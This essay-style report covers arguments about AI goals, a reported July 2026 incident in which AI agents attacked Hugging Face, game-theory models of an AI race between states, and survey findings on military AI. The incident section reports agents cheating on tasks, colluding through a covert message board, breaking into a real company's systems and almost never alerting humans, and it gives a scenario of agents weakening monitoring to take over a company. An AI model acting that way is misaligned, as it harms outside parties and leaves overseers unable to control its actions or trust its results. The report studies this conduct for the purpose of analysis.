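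Pinker thinks that a system that pursued one goal, such as making paperclips, and ignored everything else people care about would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power. He is right that a capable system should understand what people want. However, a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a fraudster understands what his victims want. Pinker's confidence that society wouldn't put such a system in charge is a belief about people, namely that they would notice the defect in time and hold back even if a competitor did not.

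The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes the premise about goals. He argues that evolved agents keep their goals from one situation to the next and resist anyone who interferes with them, whereas AI systems have short-sighted objectives that people programmed and no stake in their own continuation. Boudry accepts that more complex objectives over longer periods bring new risks, but he thinks even those objectives differ from the goals of evolved agents. If he is right, a system might resist being switched off only until its task is over. That would make a lasting takeover less likely, but it wouldn't prevent serious harm during the task.

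Hanson's argument about law and competition is an objection to the last premise. It works as long as the rest of society, including other AIs, can punish a system that breaks the rules.

### Deep atheism

The premise about what most goals have in common is a claim about possible goals, and engineers don't pick goals at random. Whether someone expects engineers to choose good ones depends partly on a general attitude that Carlsmith described in his 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk*. In a later essay, he summed up deep atheism as "a fundamental mistrust towards Nature, and towards bare intelligence". Besides not believing in God, a deep atheist refuses to assume that nature, tradition, parents or intelligence will turn out to be good. Carlsmith's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky.

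Carlsmith traces this attitude partly to an argument about priors. If no benevolent God made the world, nothing guarantees that what exists is good. Yudkowsky thinks good outcomes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, just as you shouldn't expect a sandcastle from shaking a box of sand. The likely result is worthless rather than evil. Carlsmith points out that how small that fraction is depends on a person's ethics. Someone who only asks that the sand not suffer should expect most shakes to turn out fine.

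Deep atheists mistrust intelligence because they think an agent can work out by reasoning how to reach its goals, but not which goals to have. Some philosophers believe in objective moral truths that reason can discover. If those truths also motivated anyone who discovered them, a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good without help. Carlsmith is sceptical, and notes that few of these philosophers would rely on this happening. Most would say the machine also has to care about the truths it finds.

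Pinker, Zador and LeCun separate intelligence from motives as firmly as Yudkowsky does. They conclude that an intelligent machine has no reason to want to dominate people, while he concludes that it has no reason to be kind to them and may harm them in pursuit of another goal. The two sides therefore disagree about how reliably people can give a machine the motives it lacks.

Carlsmith doesn't think rationality requires Yudkowsky's level of mistrust. A person who follows the evidence can come to trust a parent, an institution or a natural process with a good record. He finds Yudkowsky more persuasive on the cruelty of nature than on the incompetence of human institutions.

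### Would people be safe with that much power?

Yudkowsky exempts human values from his mistrust and wants them to guide the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why they should be exempt.

Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile. If a very powerful agent pursued almost everything people care about but left out one thing, such as their dislike of boredom, the future could lose nearly all its worth. One argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks what someone wants in ordinary cases may stop tracking it when an agent pushes the measure to an extreme.

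Carlsmith observes that the same argument applies to many humans. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which people repeated one perfect experience for ever, or lived happily inside simulations. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future if they controlled it. Utilitarians are another example. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

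Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than a machine that turns everything into paperclips. But he also thinks almost nobody's values would pass the test, which is so severe because it imagines an agent with complete control of the future. People live together fairly peacefully without identical values, partly because checks and balances stop their neighbours from becoming dictators. He suggests that AI alignment is also partly a problem about the balance of power. This is close to Sowell's constrained vision, in which nobody should be trusted with unchecked power, but it applies to machines as well as people.

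A balance among AIs would not be enough. If they held nearly all the power and none of them cared about people, they might bargain with one another while humans had nothing to offer. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this kind of argument can also make every newborn child look like a threat, since people's values already differ and each child adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. The reader conceded that AIs could still be dangerous if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. New people usually benefit those already here by trading with them and living under the same laws. The comparison is reassuring only if AIs would do the same, which is less likely the more their abilities exceed ours.

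### What machines learn from human writing

Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution is weaker for systems that learn from people. Developers now train the most capable language models on enormous amounts of human writing. The models did not go through natural selection, but they learn from the writing of people whose ancestors did, and that writing is full of ambition and revenge as well as kindness and duty. A model that learns to continue such text may pick up some of these motives, or at least behave as if it had them.

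A resemblance between AIs and humans could be good news. Hanson expects early AIs to share many human values and habits because people will build them to fill human roles. The AI researcher Katja Grace, quoted by Carlsmith, questions whether value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. She compares it to a human face, which is also "fragile" in that it looks wrong without a nose. Yet systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

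Yudkowsky replies that an AI's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing corrects a wrong goal if the AI behaves well in every case its trainers test. Nate Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be a mess of conflicting tendencies, whose eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith remarks that this also describes human minds rather well.

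If models acquire human motives from text, then human motives can be used to roughly estimate how machines will behave. The lower someone's opinion of humanity, the worse they should then expect machines to behave. But developers also reward models for completing tasks, which could teach the models to persist or cheat regardless of what they learned from text. Only experiments on the models can show how much each kind of training contributes to their behavior.

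### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is useful evidence because outsiders could read the agents' reasoning. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

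OpenAI had given each agent a piece of software to break into using one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, set up the covert message board and began to work together. They soon found a general method of producing the right answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and most joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI had included no such check, so the agents could have got full marks with the answers they already had.

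The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. According to this classification, 97 were interested in the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. Shared infrastructure or credentials attracted 66, and 21 wanted to help their peers. None of the categories METR listed was a wish to rule over anyone. METR had no time to check the classification carefully, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

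This fits instrumental convergence well. The agents sought information and access because these seemed useful for passing a test. A real company suffered a break-in as a result. The attack shows that AI agents can do large-scale harm without any apparent drive to dominate.

It also provides some support for the view that AI has no survival instinct. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the outcome. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they had not earned, which left them little reason to protect their runs. One reasoned that its utility might be "already near zero".

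Training had given the agents some objections to the attack, but these rarely stopped them. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Yet of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. For these agents, at least, the premise that nothing in their training would weigh heavily enough against using forbidden means was mostly true.

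Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She was struck that the agents pressed one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way". They may have learned this from human writing. But a researcher told the investigators that the agents had also been trained to collaborate with other agents, and nearly all of them were copies of the same model. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

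Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring until they controlled the company's work. A commenter suggested a simpler reading than "rogue agency", in which a system tries very hard to complete its task and communicates or hides information because that helps. This hardly contradicts Cotra, since instrumental convergence predicts danger from this kind of system.

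This attack is still far from a takeover. The agents put great effort into fooling the scorer, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. Cotra believes the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had tried. That is a judgment about what similar agents would do with a different aim, and METR did not investigate whether these agents would have done anything worse. The investigation also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the attackers were copies of that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

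## How does a view of international politics change the case for racing or restraint?

Some people believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but still want their own country to build it as fast as possible. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, summarizes their argument that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. "They" usually means China, but it can mean another company. The argument assumes that the rival would carry on if we slowed down, and that we would suffer badly if it won. A person's general view of how states behave affects both assumptions.

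### What would a rival do if we slowed down?

Most realists would expect the rival to carry on if we slowed down, because a government that stops first has no higher authority to appeal to if the other side cheats. But realists disagree about what states want. Defensive realists think states mainly want to survive, so a rival might stop if it could be sure nobody would overtake it. Offensive realists think states never feel they have enough power, and would expect the rival to treat our slowdown as an opportunity.

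Liberal institutionalists think that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let states cooperate even when they are self-interested. They would want to know what arrangements exist before predicting what a rival will do. The rival will probably keep racing if it can do so in secret, but it may well stop if inspectors would notice and it would lose trade or other agreements it values by cheating.

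Constructivists think that a state's interests and enemies depend partly on the ideas governments have about themselves and one another. The United States worries more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's, although Britain has more of them. If constructivists are right, China's response to an American slowdown in AI development depends on what Chinese officials think the slowdown means. After years of American speeches about winning a race, they might think it is a trick.

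In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models that support opposite choices between racing and restraint. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, and a concession encourages it to demand more. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. A threat that would restrain an aggressor will frighten a state that only wants security into arming faster. Neither model fits every rival, so a government has to work out which kind it faces.

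Governments may not be good at judging threats from other countries. The author Robert Wright told the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *The God Test*, that nations are famous for exaggerating threats and seeing defensive measures as offensive. Many people in Washington expect a victorious China to impose its system of government on the United States. Wright thinks they are partly projecting American foreign policy onto a country that is "not known for regime change".

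### When trust decides the matter

A simple game shows how much depends on these predictions. Two states each choose to race or to hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. A state's payoff is:

- R if both hold back
- T if it races alone
- P if both race
- S if it holds back alone

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, holding back is at least as good as racing whenever

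p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival holding back at which a state does better by holding back too. P − S is what the state loses if it holds back and the rival races, and R − T is what it loses if it races and the rival would have held back.

The table shows four cases with invented numbers. R is 10 and S is −6 in all of them. The technology is more dangerous in each successive row, which makes a state that races more likely to lose control of its AI or end up in a war, so T and P fall.

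| How dangerous racing is | T | P | R − T | P − S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 12 | 4 | −2 | 10 | None, because racing is always better |
| Some danger | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Serious danger | 4 | −2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Extreme danger | −2 | −10 | 12 | −4 | None, because restraint is always better |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 each, although they would get 10 each if both held back. In the two middle rows, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so it will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that China will hold back should favour racing if there is some danger and restraint if the danger is serious.

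Whether China would keep its word matters only in the middle rows. In the top row, the United States should race even if China would certainly hold back, and in the bottom row it should hold back even if China would certainly race. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, which puts their view at or beyond the bottom row. If T, P and S are all equally disastrous, the United States loses nothing by holding back alone, because a Chinese victory would be no worse than its own.

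### How a political view changes the payoffs

A person's view of other states affects S as well as p. S is the value of holding back while the rival races, so it depends on what a victorious rival would do. Suppose a hawk, who generally trusts military strength to keep a country safe, thinks that living under Chinese domination would be much worse than −6 and puts S at −16. In the serious-danger row, that raises the trust threshold from 40% to 70%. A dove, who generally favours restraint and diplomacy, might put S at −3, which lowers the threshold to about 14%. The hawk's pessimism therefore weakens the case for restraint in two ways, since he thinks the rival is less likely to hold back and also requires a higher probability that it will.

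With S at −16, even the extreme-danger row has a threshold (about 33%). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning about this kind of reasoning from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The three recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI for the same reason.

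Goldsmith challenged Wright on whether a winner would use such power. He doubted that the United States would overthrow China's government even if it could, because an unstable, revolutionary China would be a disaster for the world economy. Wright replied that a war could start if China merely feared being overthrown. Both could be right. In that case, S would be less terrible than each government thinks, but the two governments would still act on their fears.

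The case for racing also depends on how much military advantage the winner would gain. Rendall and his co-authors report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Others argue that spies would soon steal any lead. If either is right, the loser of the race would keep its independence, so S is higher and T is lower. A realist who completely distrusts China could accept this and have much less reason to race.

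The calculations so far also assume that the rival will do the same thing whatever we do, whereas Jervis's models are about how it reacts. Take the row with some danger, where the threshold is 80%, and suppose that China would have a 60% chance of holding back if it saw the United States hold back, but only a 10% chance if it saw the United States race. Restraint is then worth 3.6 and racing 2.6, so restraint wins even though 60% is below the threshold. If instead an American sprint would persuade China that it could not win, and so raise the chance that it holds back to 70%, racing is worth 6.2 and wins.

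A responsive rival can change even the top row's result. If China's probability of restraint were 90% after American restraint and 10% after American racing, restraint would be worth 8.4 and racing 4.8. Liberal institutionalists hope for this kind of response in a prisoner's dilemma. It requires each side to see what the other is doing early enough to respond, and to expect to deal with the other again.

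### How far competitors cut corners

States choose both whether to race and how careful to be while racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this second choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds instead of ending in disaster.

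The teams' enmity, e, measures how much each would hate to see another succeed. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team settles on a safety level of

μ / (en)

or on full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ set at 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero.

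Enmity has much the same effect in this model as a low S has in the two-player game. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be tolerable should expect a safer race, provided the racers also find that outcome tolerable. Armstrong and his co-authors did not analyse enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win, a preference that the slogan "Better dead than Red" can express.

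They also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In the example with two bitter rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. This complicates the case for openness between states, but a government can show that it isn't building a superintelligence without revealing how well it could build one, and only revealing capability is dangerous in this model. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

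Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of losing control exceed the benefit of winning. They give a safe win the value 1 and a safe loss the value 1 − W, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the winner gains over the loser. C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a probability s of avoiding catastrophe, which they set at 0.85. The state will pause if its rival pauses when

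C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. L is the state's chance of losing if both choose the same policy, and B is the speed advantage from racing. B equals (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty, so racing helps less when it is less clear what it takes to win.

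For two evenly matched states with winner-takes-all stakes and little uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), these formulas give limits of about 1.6 and 8.9. A state will race whatever its rival does if it thinks losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it thinks losing control would be more than 8.9 times as bad, it will pause whatever its rival does. In between, it will do what it expects its rival to do. As in the simple model, trust matters only between two extremes.

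These limits depend on beliefs about the rival. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, meaning that losing safely is still worth something, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A person who expects a victorious China to share some of the benefits should therefore support a pause at a lower level of danger than one who expects subjugation. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the limits even more, to about 0.8 and 2.2.

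When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins in the end, but safely, so the pause resembles a careful race more than a lasting ban. The 15% risk of catastrophe is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though readers can check the algebra themselves.

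Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm from AI as severe. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risks in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. As evidence against this trend, Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

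### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, favour the pessimistic description. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the description in the top row of the table. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) But another RAND author, Root (2026), found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential risks to such a model could create conditions for cooperation.

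Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather hold back together but each would race if it expected the other to. They reach this conclusion by accepting two assumptions made by people who want to race. The first is that whichever state builds a superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

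War is the first danger they discuss. If a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, its rivals would have strong reasons to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyber weapons or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could race without much risk of attack in only three situations. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to. The United States might keep its project secret, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

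If the racers' assumptions are right, losing control of AI is also more likely. Rivals could match slow progress, so only a sudden leap in AI capability would give one state a decisive lead, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to develop methods of control. A system that can defeat every other army can also defeat its owner's. Even if the state keeps control of the AI, the few people who command it could use it to stage the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues fear. That could end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect from Chinese authoritarianism.

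In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their table matches their argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) The trust threshold is then 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that states could cooperate even if their ways of checking on each other were far from perfect.

Another of their examples gives a very different figure. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that only wants to avoid the worst outcome will build, even though this endangers humanity. By the same arithmetic, it will hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China won't build one. The example leaves out the dangers of war and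 of dictatorship at home. If these raised the total danger of building to 40%, the state would hold back if it were more than 60% sure.

So whether the race is a trust dilemma, and how much trust it requires, depends on how large these dangers are. Katzke and Futerman say the threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but that is true only if the other payoffs stay the same. In the serious-danger row, the gap between R and P is 12 and the threshold is 40%. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 4, the gap would still be 12, but the threshold would be 80%. People could therefore agree that a two-sided race would be awful and still disagree about how much trust restraint requires, because they disagree about how much a side would gain by racing alone.

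They also suggest, too optimistically, that two states might trust each other simply because each knows that the other is rational. In a trust dilemma, it is rational to race if the rival races, so a rational state will race if it expects fear to make its rival do so. Each side needs some reason to expect restraint, such as inspections, a record of keeping agreements, or a commitment that would be damaging to break.

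### Getting ahead before slowing down

Advocates of racing often take the danger of AI seriously. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, written during the 2023 debate over a six-month pause, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years. He wanted a huge effort to make AI controllable and also wrote that "All paths to safe AGI flow through American hegemony."

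Aschenbrenner gave two main reasons for racing. He thinks holding back while a rival races would be terrible, because a totalitarian state that led in AI might dominate the world. He grew up in Berlin, with one parent from East Germany and one from West Germany, and calls the threat "very visceral". He also thinks an agreement to stop would be unstable. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, he argues, because each kept thousands of weapons and neither could gain much by secretly building more. But better chips and algorithms make powerful AI models easier to build every year, so he thinks a rogue state could soon overtake the leading countries if they all stopped.

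The second argument is stronger because it doesn't require any particular view of China. In the two-player game, it implies that mutual restraint is worth less than 10, since it may give way to a race with somebody else. Rendall and colleagues concede much of this, as they too expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They conclude that states should put more effort into sharing safety research.

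In a 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner added that a large lead would itself make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it to work on alignment and then negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also put victory before restraint in a proposal that year. He wanted an "entente" of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

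That order makes sense in the deterrence model. In the spiral model it is provocative, because a Chinese or Russian reader of Amodei's essay learns that American AI is meant to put their country at a permanent disadvantage. Katzke and Futerman make this objection, and report that Chinese strategists want "asymmetric strategic stability", in which each power remains vulnerable to the other. A programme that aimed at superiority would threaten that stability.

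Rendall's group doubts other steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into an agreement or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, which a government might not do if it didn't take the danger seriously. A person who trusts American officials will think these steps more likely to succeed, so this argument for racing depends on what one thinks of one's own government as well as the rival government.

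Wright noted that Anthropic had recently published a paper suggesting that a pause in AI development, which governments would have to coordinate globally, might soon be warranted.

### Deterrence instead of trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose discouraging racing through the threat of sabotage, which requires little trust between states. If one state tried to race ahead alone, its rivals would sabotage it, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. This threat lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, because the racer might gain nothing. It also raises S, the payoff from holding back while a rival races, because the state that held back could still stop its rival.

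The effect can be large. Suppose the threat of sabotage reduces T from 12 to 4 and raises S from −6 to 2 in the top row of the table (these numbers are also invented). Racing is then no longer always better, and the trust threshold is only 25%. This is a realist argument for restraint, since it relies on fear and self-interest.

Analysts disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If so, sabotage might start the kind of war that restraint was supposed to avoid. Jervis's two models again differ on whether a state would regard an attack on its data centres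 as a warning or as the beginning of a war.

### Is China racing?

All of these arguments for racing assume there is a race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and his co-authors quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they profit from policies that help them compete. Rendall and his co-authors add that China might start racing because Americans keep saying it already is.

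This constructivist argument is worrying if true, because the belief that a rival is racing could be self-fulfilling. It is hard to test from public statements, since a government racing in secret would also deny it. There is some evidence against the argument. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. But a company's roadmap does not prove that its government has the same plan. American behaviour is also mixed, as Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which is not what one would expect from a country in a race.

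China might hold back for reasons other than goodwill. In The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen gave a 10% chance that China will decide not to develop AI because it would undermine the established order. He thinks the Communist Party must feel threatened by the idea of not being the smartest entity in China. Aschenbrenner, who is far more hawkish, wrote that he would worry about the same thing in the Party's position. In the game, p is the probability that the rival holds back for any reason, including fear of its own citizens as well as honour.

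Cowen thinks it more likely that China will stay about a year behind in models and may make up for it with more energy. He expects neither country to beat the other. In the longer run, he expects them to cooperate against terrorists and troublesome smaller powers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against Germany while remaining rivals. He expects this even though he believes China wants to push the United States out of most of Asia, so a person can think poorly of a rival's aims and still expect some restraint.

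Wright goes further and thinks AI's dangers require countries to act as a cohesive global community, with more international governance, because many of the dangers cross borders. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens Americans wherever that person lives. He also fears that racing would increase the risk of authoritarian rule at home, because rapid AI development would cause social disorder, and disorder helps would-be dictators.

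He believes people can and must improve morally for this to work, partly by overcoming tribal instincts, though he does not predict that they will. Goldsmith found this too optimistic. Someone with Sowell's constrained vision would probably agree and prefer to rely on inspections or the threat of sabotage.

### Where the two-player model misleads

A country's decisions depend on people and companies with their own interests. An American president faces an election every four years and may gain more from a quick success than from a safe one. Companies within each country also compete with each other. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build AGI across 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

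A general belief that people are trustworthy is less reassuring when there are many developers. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of holding back, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten will. More teams also usually make the race in Armstrong's model more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. Extra teams then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that cut corners.

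Unequal leads also change the result. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, and losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. With the other settings unchanged, the formulas from Roussel's group predict that the leader will pause whatever the other state does, while the state behind will race. The leader has little to gain from taking risks, but the state behind has little chance of winning without them. More trust would not help, because the state behind would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause. It would pause only if it expected less from winning or feared an accident more.

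The two governments may also be playing different games. American officials may think AI is seriously dangerous while Chinese officials think it is safe, or the reverse. A government that thinks AI is safe will see itself in the top row and race, however honest it is. So p depends partly on what the rival believes about the technology. An American who wants China to hold back may achieve more by sharing evidence of the danger than by trying to improve relations in general.

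Even imperfect monitoring helps with ordinary mistrust. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China will keep an agreement, and an inspection would catch a violation 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, one clean inspection raises the official's estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%. That is well above the 40% threshold for serious danger but just below the 80% threshold for some danger.

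Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst for a technology that is used throughout a country and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. AI in general fits this description, but Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence doesn't, because it would need exceptionally large data centres that satellites could see and that a country could keep separate from its military computers. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

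The choice between racing and holding back also leaves out other policies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, for example by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled attacks. In the two-player game, such preparations would raise S, since a country that can protect itself has less to fear from a rival that races.

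Rendall and his co-authors recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, even with rivals. No government gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though the two countries were pointing those weapons at each other. Hawks and doves could both support doing the same with AI, as long as the methods didn't also help the rival build more powerful systems.

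## Do surveys find these beliefs behind public attitudes to AI?

Most people have never calculated a trust threshold or read Sowell, but they may still have a general view of rival states or of people in power, and that view may affect what they think about AI. Researchers can test whether these views are correlated with attitudes to AI by asking the same people about both.

The clearest results are about how hawkishness relates to support for military uses of AI. But it is hard to find a survey that compares hawks with doves, or people who fear China with people who don't, on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is or whether they would support a pause or a treaty. Some researchers have asked the public about regulating or banning AI, but they tested other explanations for people's views, such as trust in government.

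### Hawks, doves and military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people early in 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They preregistered the study, meaning that they put their hypotheses and methods on record before collecting the data. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7:

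- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying targets for future air strikes
- suggesting attacks during combat
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

People might judge these uses by their opinion of AI in general, by whether they think a machine should ever be allowed to decide to kill, or by how hawkish they are. Jungherr and colleagues measured all of these beliefs by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. They then estimated how much support for these uses rises with each belief, holding the other beliefs, age, gender and education constant.

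Perceived benefits of AI were the best predictor of support for military AI. Respondents who scored one point higher on the seven-point benefits scale were on average 0.45 points more supportive. Those who scored one point higher on hawkishness were 0.17 points more supportive, and moral opposition to killing by machines was associated with almost no difference. Because answers vary more on some scales than on others, the table shows the change in support, in points, when each predictor rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ.

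| Predictor | All six uses | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Hawkishness | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Age | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Moral opposition to killing by machines | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Across the six uses, hawkishness matters nearly twice as much as age but much less than perceived benefits. The most hawkish possible respondent would be about 1 point more supportive than the most dovish, if they were alike in everything else. The gap between respondents who see the most and the least benefit would be 2.7 points. A 65-year-old would be about a third of a point more supportive than a 25-year-old. Men were 0.1 points more supportive than women, and a master's degree made no difference.

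The model doesn't include people's knowledge or use of AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience with AI affects people's views of military AI more than fear of killer robots does. But they measured opinions about AI's benefits to society, and someone can believe in those benefits without using AI much.

The hawkishness result is also limited as evidence about attitudes to AI, because a hawk who approves of AI that picks targets probably approves of tanks and missiles too. Without ratings of comparable weapons that contain no AI, we can't tell whether hawks favor AI in particular or a strong army in general.

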